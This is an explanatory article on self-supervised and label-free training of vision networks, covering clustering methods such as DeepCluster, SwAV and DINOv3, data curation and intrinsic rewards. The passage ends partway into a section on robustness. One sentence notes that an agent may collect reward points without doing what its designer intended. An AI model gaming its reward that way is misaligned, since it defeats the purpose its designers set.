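# Self-directed data gathering and intrinsic motivation in neural networks

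## Labels, rewards and training signals made from the data

In machine learning, self-directed data gathering means that a neural network has some influence over the data it learns from. One way to bring this about is intrinsic motivation, a term from psychology. Researchers give an artificial agent points for encountering something new or for learning something, whether or not that helps with a task. Both topics belong to a wider effort to train networks without human labels, which are answers that people attach to training examples, such as the word "dog" on a photograph.

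Organising data, choosing data and wanting to learn are easily confused in accounts of these systems. A network that sorts ten million unlabelled photographs by likeness organises data, but it doesn't choose which photographs it receives. A robot whose program picks the next toy to handle does choose its data, but that doesn't settle whether the robot wants to learn anything.

### Learning from an error

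A neural network is a calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A photograph enters the network as a list of pixel values. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function and passes the results to the next layer. One of the intermediate layers produces a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, called the photograph's representation, and the last layers compute an output from that list.

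The weights start out random, so the first outputs are worthless. A training program compares each output with a target and boils the mismatch down to one number, the error. For every weight it then computes a slope, meaning how fast the error would rise if that weight rose a little, and moves the weight a short way against the slope:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

Suppose that raising one weight by 0.01 would raise the error by 0.002. The slope is 0.2, and with a step size of 0.1 the program lowers that weight by 0.02. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for finding these slopes, computes them for all the weights in a single backward pass through the network. The program repeats the cycle over many batches of examples, and the error gradually falls. The arithmetic is the same whether a person typed the target or a program took it from the data.

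### One photograph of a dog

A photograph of a dog on a beach might have the label "dog", chosen by a person. The network outputs a probability for every class on a fixed list, and the target is the labelled class. A common measure of error is surprise, which is higher when the network assigned a lower probability to the right answer. In bits, surprise is −log₂(p), where p is that probability. If p is 1/4, the surprise is 2 bits; at 1/2 it is 1 bit, and at 1 it is zero. Lowering the error therefore means shifting probability towards "dog" and away from the other classes.

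The best-known collection of such labels is ImageNet. Its standard version has 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, according to *How many labels do you need?* (2026), a comparison of vision models on marine species. Networks trained on ImageNet set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, and researchers soon found that the representations these networks learned were useful for many other visual tasks. Labelling that many images takes a lot of human work, which is one reason to look for other sources of training targets.

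In self-supervised learning, a network trains on targets made from the data itself. For example, the network can receive a picture of a dog without the label "dog" and with the muzzle covered, and have to fill the gap. *Maybe you don't need a U-Net* (2025), a paper on microscope images of materials, describes the training target in this kind of task as the whole uncovered image. The error can be the difference between the pixels the network predicts and the pixels under the cover. Ears, fur and the direction the animal faces all help to predict a muzzle, so weights that respond to them lower the error. Language models do the same with text when they predict the next word.

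People still have to invent these artificial tasks, and *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), a report on a vision model from Meta with seven billion weights, describes designing them carefully as the main difficulty of the method. Its history of the field includes networks that guessed the relative position of two patches, put shuffled patches back in order or restored the colour to a grey picture. Later networks predicted the representation of the hidden region instead of its pixels, which gave higher-level features. That makes sense for the beach photograph, where the exact position of each grain of sand is hard to predict and of little use.

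The DINO family of models, which includes DINOv3, relies largely on a different task. The training program makes two altered views of the same photograph, such as a close crop of a dog's head and a wide view with shifted colours, and adjusts the weights until the two views have consistent representations. DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, learned this way from 142 million unlabelled images. The network does not learn a word for the dog, but its representation of the dog may lie close to those of other dogs. Clustering uses this closeness to sort examples into groups.

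Training by reward needs an action. Let the network see the photograph only through a small movable window, and let its output be the next place to point the window. After five glimpses, a separate classifier guesses what the picture shows. The network receives a reward of 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. A system that acts in this way is an agent, and the rule by which it turns what it has observed into an action is its policy. Here the policy is the network. (A human label has crept back in, since somebody had to say that the right guess was "dog".)

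A reward carries less information than a label. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes a teacher, who can tell the learner what it should have done, from a critic, which only scores what it did. When only a score is available, the training program tries different actions, then raises the probability of those that led to more reward than usual and lowers the probability of the rest.

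The score may also come late. Four of the five glimpses in the example earn nothing when they happen, although the first may have found the dog. Reinforcement learning, the general name for training by reward, deals with this by maximising a sum over time. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the sum in its usual form:

expected return = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

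R is the reward for taking action a in state s at step t, E is the average over possible outcomes under the policy, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 at the fifth glimpse (t = 4) counts as about 0.66 at the first.

*Self-supervised pretraining for an iterative image size agnostic vision transformer* (2026) describes a recent system that takes in an image through successive glimpses and uses all three kinds of training, each for a separate part. The researchers first trained the main network to represent images, using ImageNet pictures with the labels removed. They then froze it, meaning they stopped changing its weights, and used labels to train a small classifier on top to name what the pictures show, with glimpses at random places. Finally, they froze the classifier too and used reinforcement learning to train a policy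 that chooses where to look.

Some agents also have a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe next, given an action. If the window shows the dog's ear and the action moves the window down, the world model might predict an eye. The training target is whatever the window shows next, so the network is self-supervised and needs no labels. Agents can use world models to plan by comparing the predicted results of several actions before taking one.

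A world model that gives probabilities also allows a measure of uncertainty. Entropy is the average surprise over all possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability p:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A toss of a fair coin has an entropy of one bit. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, the entropy is about 0.47 bits, and if it has two heads, the entropy is zero. Watching a thousand tosses of a fair coin does not lower the entropy of the next one, which is a problem for any agent rewarded for surprise, because it can keep getting reward from watching the coin.

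### Who decides what

Each of these procedures depends on decisions about what counts as the right answer, how examples are grouped, and which examples the network sees. Removing the labels changes who makes some of these decisions, but people are still involved.

Lao (2026) argues in *Position* that a computer vision network absorbs people's preferences from its training images even when it sees no labels. An object sits in the middle of an image because a photographer framed it there and the maker of a dataset kept the picture. In an ordinary image search, for example, the top results for "tiger" mostly show standard poses in the centre of the frame, and many of the cups have their handles on the right.

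Two searches illustrate the point but don't measure it. Lao has better evidence from the DINO family, whose accuracy on ImageNet rises with more training images when those images centre on objects and drops when they are more generic. Part of that drop may come from the test, since ImageNet is itself a collection of pictures of objects, but the choice of images plainly matters. DINOv3 addresses that choice as a separate problem, using an automatic method to select a large background set and mixing in some ImageNet pictures, which people had originally gathered for a labelling project.

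The training task also contains assumptions. Training a network to produce similar representations for a close crop and a wide view assumes that cropping does not change what a picture shows. Lao acknowledges that some assumptions come more from the physical world than from human taste. For instance, a network that learns to judge depth can use the geometry that links different measurements of one scene.

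The table shows who makes each decision in a typical system of each kind.

| Learner | What counts as the right answer | How examples are grouped | Which examples it meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-trained classifier | People, who label each example | People, who write the list of classes | People, who collect the dataset |
| Self-supervised model | The data, under a task that people design | The network, through similarity between representations | People, who collect and filter the data, sometimes with automatic tools |
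| Model that selects its own examples | Usually people, who label what it selects | Usually people, who write the list of classes | The model, from a pool that people assemble |
| Agent rewarded for curiosity | The next observation, for its world model; a formula that people write, for its reward | The network, through similarity between representations | The agent, through its actions, in surroundings that people usually provide |

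Models that select their own training examples predate the recent interest in them. In *Intrinsically motivated machines*, Kaplan and Oudeyer point out that "active learners", which search for the examples that will teach them most efficiently, closely resemble what statisticians call optimal experiment design.

An agent's actions affect the data it collects, whatever its reward. A robot that earns points for reaching a door will collect a lot of data about the door as a by-product. With a curiosity reward, the robot earns points for gathering the data itself.

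### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

An extrinsic reward is a score for achieving a task that someone has set. Yu and colleagues give the example of a simulated walking figure whose designers add points for staying upright and moving forward and subtract points for effort. Such a formula is hard to write because an agent may find a way to collect the points without doing what the designer intended.

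An intrinsic reward is a score computed from the agent's own experience or learning, with no reference to a set task. The walker might earn points whenever its world model predicts badly, for example. Engineers often combine the two:

r = λ r_int + (1 − λ) r_ext

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. With λ at 0.25, an intrinsic reward of 2 and an extrinsic reward of 0 give a total of 0.5. The part of the program that adjusts the policy can work from that total without a record of how much came from the task.

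The word "intrinsic" comes from research on people and animals. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* (Ryan and Deci, 2000) defines intrinsic motivation as doing an activity "for its inherent satisfactions rather than for some separable consequence". To measure it, experimenters often give a person a task, announce that the work is over, and leave the person alone with the task and some other diversions. Because no reward is on offer, they treat more time spent on the task as a sign of stronger intrinsic motivation. The term apparently dates from a 1950 paper by the psychologist Harry Harlow, whose rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without food or any other reward. The leading theory of the time traced all behaviour to bodily needs such as hunger, or to things an animal had learned to associate with those needs, and could not easily explain why the monkeys worked at the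 puzzles.

In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan distinguish intrinsic motivation from internal motivation. Engineers sometimes confuse the two by taking "intrinsic" to mean "inside the machine". A child who does homework to avoid punishment has an external reason. A child who does it to get a dream job years later has an internal reason, but the homework is still only a means to an end. The motivation is intrinsic only if the child enjoys the homework itself. Where a reward is produced also can't show whether it is intrinsic, because an animal's nervous system produces all of its reward signals, including those for food, as Singh, Lewis and colleagues explain in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*.

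Singh and colleagues doubt that there is a sharp line between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. In their simulations, a search program tried many reward formulas and kept those whose agents did best on a separate measure of evolutionary fitness. The best formulas could reward both intrinsically and extrinsically motivated behaviour, and no computational feature distinguished the intrinsic rewards. The rewarded behaviours differed in how directly they led to success, since eating improves fitness soon, while exploring improves it later and less reliably. Engineers can usually rely on a cruder test, which is whether the reward formula refers to a task that somebody has set.

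Baldassarre (2019) observes in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning* that hunger fades after a meal and returns, whereas interest in a particular piece of information tends to disappear for good once the learner has it. Similarly, a walker rewarded for its world model's prediction errors gets less reward for the same movement as the model improves, so the policy has to learn from a reward that keeps changing.

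An intrinsic reward is a number in a training procedure. Singh and colleagues say that the source and meaning of a reward are irrelevant to the theory and algorithms of reinforcement learning. Calling the reward a motive is a further claim, which Barto makes. He argues that a machine can be motivated to learn, but that learning from surprise is not enough to show it. Any network that adjusts its weights when a prediction fails learns from surprise, including an ordinary classifier trained on labels. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne had a stronger idea in mind, that surprise moves an animal to act.

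A curiosity reward comes closer to Berlyne's idea, because during training it changes what the agent does next. But engineers often stop training and deploy the policy with its weights frozen, so rewards can no longer change it. The policy may still explore. Whether that exploration counts as a drive depends on how "drive" is defined, and we cannot decide it from the reward formula alone.

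## How a network groups data that nobody has labelled

A program can sort data into groups without a neural network. The best-known method, k-means, goes back to the 1950s and works on anything that comes as a list of numbers. A person first chooses k, the number of groups, and the program picks k starting points, called centres. The program then assigns every data point to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its points. It repeats these two steps until no point changes group.

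Suppose the points are 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12, and k is 2. Most people would immediately see a low group and a high group. Both centres start in the low group, at 1 and 2, which makes the task harder.

| Round | Centres before | First group | Second group | Centres after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 2, 3, 10, 11, 12 | 1 and 7.6 |
| 2 | 1 and 7.6 | 1, 2, 3 | 10, 11, 12 | 2 and 11 |
| 3 | 2 and 11 | 1, 2, 3 | 10, 11, 12 | 2 and 11 |

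In the first round, five points go to the centre at 2, which then moves to their average, 7.6. The points 2 and 3 are now closer to 1 than to 7.6, so they switch groups, and the centres move to 2 and 11 and stay there.

The procedure lowers the sum of squared distances between points and their centres:

total = Σ (point − its centre)²

In the example, the total starts at 246 and ends at 4. Neither step can raise it, so k-means always stops, although from a bad start it can stop at a poor grouping. The total doesn't help in choosing k, because adding groups can lower it further. It can fall to 2.5 with three groups and is zero with six, when each point has its own centre.

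The Finnish researcher Teuvo Kohonen introduced the self-organising map in the 1980s. It is a grid of units, each holding a list of numbers as long as the input. For every input, the program finds the unit whose list is closest to the input and moves that list a little towards it. It also moves the lists of neighbouring units on the grid, but by less. After many inputs, units that sit side by side respond to similar things, and the grid works as a flat map of the data.

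Both methods judge similarity by distance, and the distance between raw pixels is a poor guide to whether two photographs show the same thing. A photograph of a white dog on snow differs from one of a black dog on grass in nearly every pixel, but from one of a white cat on the same snow in far fewer. Grouping photographs by content therefore requires a better representation than raw pixels. A deep network could provide one if there were a way to train it without labels.

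### The unit that responded to cats

A network built at Google became famous in 2012 for discovering cats on YouTube. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained it for three days on 1,000 machines, using one frame from each of 10 million videos. It had a billion connections, over ten times as many as other large networks of the time.

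The network was trained to rebuild each frame from its own internal code, with a penalty that favoured codes in which few units were active. It did not sort the frames into groups. After training, the researchers looked for units that responded to particular things. For cats, they used 10,000 pictures of cat faces and 18,409 other pictures, tried 20 thresholds on every unit, and reported the unit that separated the two sets best. That unit was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 64.8% for answering "no cat" to every picture.

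A ten-point lead is modest, and some of it could be luck, since the researchers used the labelled test pictures to choose the best of a great many units. But the same search through a network with random weights found no unit that scored above 66.0%, and k-means on shrunken images scored 68.5%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from training. The researchers ran a stronger control for faces, where the best unit scored 81.7%. They removed every training frame in which a face detector found a face and retrained the network, and the best score dropped to 72.5%, slightly below that of a simple template cut from a training image.

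A network can develop a unit that is selective for cat faces without being told which frames contain cats. However, the unit was not a reliable cat detector, and people needed labels to find it because nothing in the network marked it as representing a category. The project's main benchmark result also relied on labels. After further training on labelled ImageNet pictures, the network classified 15.8% of test images correctly across about 22,000 categories, compared with 13.6% for the same design trained without the unlabelled stage.

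### Training on cluster numbers

DeepCluster, a method from Facebook's AI laboratory, brought clustering more directly into large-scale training. Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features*, started from the fact that even an untrained network's representation carries a little information. They cite a test of AlexNet, a standard image network, with random weights. A small classifier trained on its output correctly labelled 12% of ImageNet pictures, where chance is 0.1%. The result is above chance because AlexNet is a convolutional network, meaning that it applies the same small filters across the picture, so similar local patterns produce similar numbers wherever they occur.

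DeepCluster builds on that weak signal by repeating a cycle:

1. Run every ImageNet image through the network and record its representation.
2. Sort the representations into 10,000 groups with k-means.
3. Use each image's group number as a pseudo-label, a target that the system assigns itself, and train the network to predict it from random crops and mirror images.
4. Return to the first step with the new weights.

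The early pseudo-labels are crude, but to predict an image's group from a random crop, the network has to learn features that are still recognizable after cropping. The next round of k-means then groups the images by those features. The full run made 500 passes through the collection and took 12 days on one graphics processor, with k-means using about a third of that time.

The researchers compared the groups with ImageNet's labels, which the network had never received, to see what the groups contained. They used a measure of agreement that is 0 when two groupings are unrelated and 1 when either one determines the other. Agreement with the labels rose throughout training. Agreement between the groups in one round and the next stayed below 0.8 even late in training, so many images kept changing groups, apparently without harm. Some units in the last convolutional layer responded to kinds of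 object, while others responded to drawings or blurred backgrounds. These are also reasonable ways to sort photographs, though ImageNet's classes don't follow them.

DeepCluster scored 73.7 for classification on PASCAL VOC, a smaller collection of labelled photographs, after further training with labels. The best earlier method without labels scored 67.7, and a network trained on ImageNet labels scored 79.9.

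### Collapse

A network that sets its own targets can reach zero error without learning anything, a failure researchers call collapse. If it assigns every image to group 7, it can output "group 7" for any input with an error of zero bits.

When a group becomes empty, DeepCluster copies the centre of another group, shifts the copy slightly and divides that group's images between the two centres. It also draws training images evenly across groups, so that a group of 100,000 images does not have far more influence on training than a group of 50.

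SwAV, a successor, prevents collapse by a rule about group sizes. Caron, Misra and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments*, wanted to avoid regrouping the whole collection again and again, so SwAV groups images one batch at a time. It makes two altered views of each image and compares them with about 3,000 prototypes, which are learned lists of numbers that act as group centres. The result for each view is a code that says how strongly the view belongs to each prototype. The network then has to predict each view's code from the other view:

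error = ℓ(z₁, q₂) + ℓ(z₂, q₁)

Here z₁ and z₂ are the representations of the two views, q₁ and q₂ are their codes, and ℓ is the surprise of the prediction, averaged over the prototypes and weighted by the code.

Within each batch, SwAV has to spread the images evenly over the prototypes. Suppose a batch has four images, there are two prototypes, A and B, and all four images resemble A more. The program must still give two of them to B, and it chooses the two that fit B best. The codes now differ, so a constant output can't predict them all. But codes can be fractional, and if every image belongs half to A and half to B, the split is even and the images are indistinguishable again. Caron and colleagues saw this happen when they set a smoothing term in the code calculation too high, so they kept it low.

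DINO, the first of the family that leads to DINOv3, uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. Each copy turns a view of an image into probabilities over a large number of unnamed groups. The teacher receives only wide views and the student also receives small crops, and training adjusts the student to match the teacher. According to Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, the teacher's weights follow the student's at a distance:

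teacher weights ← λ × teacher weights + (1 − λ) × student weights

Because λ starts at 0.996, the teacher is a slow average of past students. Training failed when the researchers copied the student's latest weights into the teacher instead. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), a comparison of image networks, describes the teacher's outputs as pseudo-labels, which DeepCluster also uses.

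DINO can collapse in two ways. The teacher may put every image in one group, or it may spread every image evenly over all groups. To counter this, DINO centres the teacher's outputs by subtracting their running average over recent images, then sharpens them by exaggerating the remaining differences.

Suppose the teacher's raw outputs for groups A and B are 5.0 and 3.0 for one picture, and 5.2 and 2.8 for another. Group A scores higher both times. Subtracting each group's average, 5.1 for A and 2.9 for B, leaves −0.1 and 0.1 for the first picture and 0.1 and −0.1 for the second. B now scores higher for the first picture and A for the second, but only by 55% to 45% when the scores are converted to probabilities. Sharpening divides the scores by a small constant before this conversion. With a constant of 0.04, the value DINO starts from, the split becomes 99.3% to 0.7%.

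Centring alone would push the outputs towards an even spread, and sharpening alone would push them towards a single group. *The Common Stability Mechanism behind most Self-Supervised Learning Approaches* (2024) reports a test of the second case on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Without centring, DINO collapsed, and the average output that centring would have removed grew rapidly.

DINO learned from ImageNet pictures without their labels. A simple classifier, trained with labels on DINO's frozen representation, then classified 80.1% of test pictures correctly. The network's attention maps, which show how much weight it gives to each part of a picture, also traced the outlines of objects, although nobody had marked any outlines.

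### DINOv3

DINOv3 (2025) has about six times as many weights as DINOv2 and trained for a million steps on batches of 4,096 images. It sorts whole images into about 256,000 unnamed groups. Siméoni and colleagues replaced DINO's centring with SwAV's method of dividing images evenly among groups, and added a loss term that spreads out the representations in each batch. In a second task, the student network learns to match the teacher network's output for image patches that only the teacher receives.

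Long training brought a different trouble. The network kept getting better at naming pictures, but after about 200,000 steps it got worse at segmentation, which means assigning every pixel to an object or surface. Patches that had nothing to do with each other had drifted towards similar representations. The remedy, Gram anchoring, goes back to an early copy of the teacher, from before the drift:

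error = ‖XXᵀ − GGᵀ‖²

The rows of X are the current representations of an image's patches, and the rows of G are those from the early copy. Multiplying each table by its own transpose gives the similarity of every pair of patches, so the penalty preserves the pattern of similarities while leaving the representations free to change. ADE20K is a segmentation test on everyday scenes, scored by how much the predicted regions overlap the true ones. In the researchers' comparison, the penalty raised this score from 50.3 to 55.7. The finished model reached 55.9, compared with 49.5 for DINOv2, with the network frozen and only one linear layer trained on labels.

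The model was still a reference point in autumn 2026. *UltraBench 2* (2026), a set of tests on ultrasound images, includes it as a strong general-purpose baseline, and *CorrCLIPv2* (2026), a paper on segmentation, ends its history of the DINO line with it. A theoretical paper, *Information theoretic underpinning of self-supervised learning by clustering* (2026), tries to explain mathematically why the existing models work.

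### Clustering the collection before training

Besides supplying the targets, clustering can decide which images go into the training set. Web images are unevenly distributed, with far more dogs and website screenshots than plungers, and this imbalance leads to worse representations. Vo, Khalidov and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Automatic Data Curation for Self-Supervised Learning* by resampling ImageNet so that a few classes dominated. Accuracy fell from 82.7% with balanced classes to 57.0% in the most uneven version.

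Running k-means on the collection and taking the same number of images from each group doesn't balance the subjects well, because k-means splits common subjects into many groups. In one run on web images, 300 of the 10,000 groups consisted of websites. Suppose 5,000 points are spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.1, with two more at 2 and two at 3, and k-means has to divide them into three groups. Centres at 1, 2 and 3 look right and give a total squared distance of 16.7. Splitting the 5,000 points into two groups and putting the other four together cuts that total to about a third. Since k-means tries to minimise the total, it favours the second grouping.

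Vo and colleagues therefore cluster the centres as well. For data on a line, the density of k-means centres follows the cube root of the density of the data, so a stretch with 1,000 times as many points gets only 10 times as many centres. Clustering those centres brings the ratio down to about 2. In d dimensions the cube root becomes the power d/(d + 2), which is close to 1 for representations with many dimensions, so each round flattens the distribution much less, which makes repetition important. The researchers used four levels, with 10 million, 500,000, 50,000 and 10,000 groups. On the upper three they clustered again ten times, each time using only points near the current centres. Then they sampled evenly from the top level down.

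Balancing the data reduced a pool of 743 million web images to a selection of 100 million. Networks trained for equally long on each set did about equally well on ordinary ImageNet pictures (85.0% for the pool and 85.7% for the selection). The selection gave much better results on rarer subjects, both in pictures chosen to be difficult (75.4%, against 65.8% for the pool) and in pictures of plant and animal species (80.6%, against 72.2%). It gave slightly worse results on segmentation and judging depth, probably because those tests consist largely of interiors and buildings, which made up 5% of the pool but only 0.6% of the selection.

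DINOv3 used the same method on a larger scale. Siméoni and colleagues began with about 17 billion public Instagram images, represented them with DINOv2, clustered them on five levels and kept 1,689 million. They then added two further parts. One consists of images from the pool that resemble those in chosen "seed" datasets, and the other of existing research datasets, including ImageNet, which alone fills one training batch in ten. Shorter training runs compared the ingredients:

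| Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Species accuracy (iNaturalist 2021) | Landmark search (Paris) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unselected pool | 84.8 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Balanced by clustering | 85.4 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| Similar to seed datasets | 86.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Full mixture | 87.2 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

Clustering accounted for much of the improvement, especially on landmarks. But choosing images by their similarity to existing datasets gave better results on ImageNet and on species.

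The method has spread beyond photographs. *MarineSet* (2026) applies it to underwater sound recordings. *Reference-Guided Data Curation for 3D Medical Vision-Language Pretraining* (2026) notes its use on microscope slides in pathology, but argues that it does not carry over directly to radiology, where scans are three-dimensional and each report describes a whole scan.

### How far the network organises its own data

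People decide a good deal beforehand, but the network groups the data itself. Nobody told DeepCluster which photographs belonged together, yet its groups came to agree better with ImageNet's labels as training went on.

Researchers choose which differences between images the network should ignore. DINO's training crops and blurs pictures, alters their colours and inverts some of their tones, and trains the student network to give the same answer anyway. Caron and colleagues write in their account of SwAV that such transformations "define the invariances encoded in the features". Ignoring these differences is sensible for recognising a dog, but a fruit grower who wanted to separate ripe berries from unripe ones would need the network to notice colour. DeepCluster goes further by using a fixed edge-detecting filter to remove colour before training. With colour left in, most filters in the network's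 first layer captured only colour, which the researchers considered of little use for classifying objects.

People also set the number of groups. For DeepCluster, Caron and colleagues tried several values and kept 10,000 because it gave the best results on labelled PASCAL VOC pictures. They had expected 1,000 to work best, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes. Vo and colleagues have no rule for choosing the number and say they relied on intuition and convenience. The exact number may not matter much within a sensible range, since their average results changed little when they roughly doubled the number of groups at every level.

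The preference for groups of similar size is a further assumption, and it suits ImageNet, which people built with classes of roughly equal size. Caron and colleagues acknowledged that this might have inflated DeepCluster's results, and they repeated the training on a million random Flickr photographs. The PASCAL VOC score fell from 73.7 to 69.3, still above the 67.7 of the best rival, which had trained on ImageNet. DeepCluster therefore benefited from ImageNet's orderly data but did not need it to outperform its rivals.

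The automatic selection in Vo's pipeline depended on ImageNet, a collection that people had put together by hand. The pipeline needs a representation before it can cluster anything, and the standard version took it from a network trained on ImageNet pictures without labels. When the researchers instead used a network trained on the raw web pool, accuracy on the difficult pictures fell from 66.4% to 39.6%, below the 46.9% reached with no selection.

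Finally, researchers still use labels to evaluate the groups. Nearly every score above comes from labelled test pictures, and usually from a small classifier trained on labels too. A network that grouped pictures by background blur would score badly on these tests even if its groups were perfectly consistent. Developers keep the settings that score well, so human categories influence the design even though the main training run uses no labels.

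The networks in these methods do not seek out data. DeepCluster outputs a group number and DINO a set of probabilities, and neither output moves a camera or starts a download. DeepCluster comes closest, because its groups affect how often each image appears in training. But the images are already on disk, and a fixed rule gives each group an equal share of training without estimating what the network would learn from it. In Vo's pipeline, an earlier, frozen network supplies the representations, and the selection is finished before the new network sees its first image, so how well the new network groups the images does not affect which ones it receives.

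## How networks trained without labels differ from networks trained on labels

A network trained without labels has no output that means "dog", so researchers can't count its right answers. They usually test its representation instead.

For the first test, researchers freeze the network and use labels to train a single layer on top, called a linear probe. The probe computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, then predicts the class with the highest score. Because one layer can compute little by itself, a good result means that the information was already in the representation in an easily readable form.

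The second test is transfer, which uses the network on a task it was not trained for, such as naming scenes or judging depth. Researchers may keep the network frozen again or fine-tune it, which means training all its weights further on labelled examples of the new task. Fine-tuning usually gives higher scores, but it can also hide a representation's faults by repairing them, as Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022) point out in *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images*.

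### Removing only the labels

Goyal and colleagues compared two versions of a convolutional network with 693 million weights. One trained on ImageNet with its labels. The other trained on the same pictures without them, using the clustering method SwAV. Linear probes on the frozen networks gave these scores:

| Test | Trained with labels | Trained without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Objects (ImageNet) | 80.6 | 78.4 |
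| Objects (PASCAL VOC) | 89.4 | 91.4 |
| Scenes (Places205) | 56.0 | 60.1 |
| Species (iNaturalist 2018) | 47.2 | 47.5 |

The label-trained network did better on ImageNet, where the test repeats its training task. It did worse on scenes, by four points.

The missing labels may not explain all of that difference, because many self-supervised methods also use design choices that help networks trained on labels. One is the projector, a few extra layers placed between the representation and the training task and discarded after training. The layers nearest the task tend to specialise in it, so the projector keeps some of that specialisation out of the representation. *No Reason for No Supervision* (2022) gave label-trained networks a projector and the many small crops that SwAV and DINO use, and they transferred better to new tasks.

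### What a label discards

When an image is labeled "dog", a network's error depends only on the probability it assigns to "dog". A dog asleep on a sofa and a dog jumping on a beach have the same label, so the network can ignore pose, background and depth and give both images identical representations without increasing its error. A self-supervised network usually has to distinguish more. In DINOv3, for instance, a student network has to match a teacher network's output for image patches hidden from the student, and information about the dog's pose helps it predict that output.

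*Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) compared networks trained with and without labels by predicting five finger measurements from their frozen representations of 8,000 hand photographs. The score, R², is the share of the variation in a measurement that the predictions explain. A large version of DINOv3, which was trained without labels, scored 0.556, while two networks trained on ImageNet labels scored 0.379 and 0.405. The paper attributes the gap mainly to the training objective, but DINOv3 had also learned from far more images. Training the better label-trained network on a larger version of ImageNet raised its score to 0.455, so the amount of data explains some of the difference.

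Goyal and colleagues found a different result on a simpler task with their matched pair of networks. They showed both networks small black-and-white shapes and trained a classifier to read off each shape's location and orientation. The label-trained network scored 95.1% for location and 75.8% for orientation, and the one trained without labels scored 95.7% and 75.2%. ImageNet's labels don't reward a network for keeping either kind of information, but the label-trained network kept both, so labels allow a network to discard such information without forcing it to.

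Labels also add something. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for single numbers in a representation that distinguish one broad group of pictures from the rest. A number passed if a random picture from the group outranked a random other picture more than 70% of the time. For primates, 107 numbers passed in a label-trained network and 30 in DINOv2. For dogs, eight passed in the label-trained network and none in DINOv2. Still, DINOv2 had at least one such number for nine of the twelve groups, so much of the grouping appears without labels and becomes sharper with them. (The two networks had the same architecture but did not learn from the same images.)

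### Captions and web images

Today's strongest alternatives to self-supervised networks mostly learn from captions. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, trains an image network and a text network together so that a picture's representation is close to its own caption's representation and far from those of other captions. People wrote the captions, usually to accompany pictures on the web rather than to sort them into a fixed list of classes.

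Siméoni and colleagues compared the frozen DINOv3 with two caption-trained networks, Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder:

| Test | DINOv3 | SigLIP 2 | Perception Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 88.4 | 89.1 | 89.3 |
| Objects in unusual positions (ObjectNet) | 79.0 | 78.6 | 80.2 |
| Species (iNaturalist 2021) | 89.8 | 82.7 | 87.0 |
| Segmentation (ADE20K) | 55.9 | 42.7 | 38.9 |
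| Error in judging indoor depth (lower is better) | 0.309 | 0.494 | 0.590 |
| Finding the same museum piece (Met) | 55.4 | 13.9 | 10.6 |

DINOv3 is about as good as its rivals at naming objects and much better at tasks that depend on where things are or on which particular object a picture shows. The DINOv3 paper also lists a network with 22 billion weights, trained on three to four billion labelled images, which scored 89.5 on ImageNet and 74.3 on ObjectNet under a slightly different test procedure.

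The table compares fully trained networks that differ in the images they were trained on, their size and much else about their training, so we can't use it to determine what captions or labels contribute.

In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP, which learns from captioned images, and DINO, which learns from images alone, with the same architecture on the same 10 million images, for 20 passes each. Their accuracy on ImageNet was almost equal, at 65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO. But CLIP was far better at telling car models apart (74.7%, against 54.1%) and better at distinguishing bird species (52.3%, against 43.0%). Two similar cars may differ only in a badge or the shape of a headlight, and a caption that names the car model encourages the network to detect such details. With each network connected to a language model, the CLIP version also answered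 more questions about text in pictures correctly (47.5%, against 40.0%).

A much larger experiment found that the advantage in reading text can disappear. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of network on the same two billion web images, giving the captions only to CLIP. They built versions with one to seven billion weights, then tested each by connecting it to a language model and asking questions about pictures from 16 test sets. CLIP largely stopped improving at three billion weights. The self-supervised network kept improving, and from five billion weights its average score was higher than CLIP's.

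The self-supervised network still did poorly on questions about text and charts. With two billion weights, it scored 26.8 on those questions, while CLIP scored 36.1. Fan and colleagues then retrained it on only the 1.3% of images that contained charts, tables or documents, repeating them so that training lasted as long as before. The score rose to 40.4. The choice of images thus made up for the missing captions, at least on this test. That choice still relied on language, because the researchers found the images with a model that had learned from text.

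Both experiments hold the images fixed, but they compare self-supervision with captions. Neither includes a network trained on the same web images with a fixed list of class labels.

### Distorted and unfamiliar pictures

Early image networks often failed to recognise a dog through fog or on a noisy screen, which people can do. Many researchers hoped that training without labels would help, since children learn to see without millions of labels.

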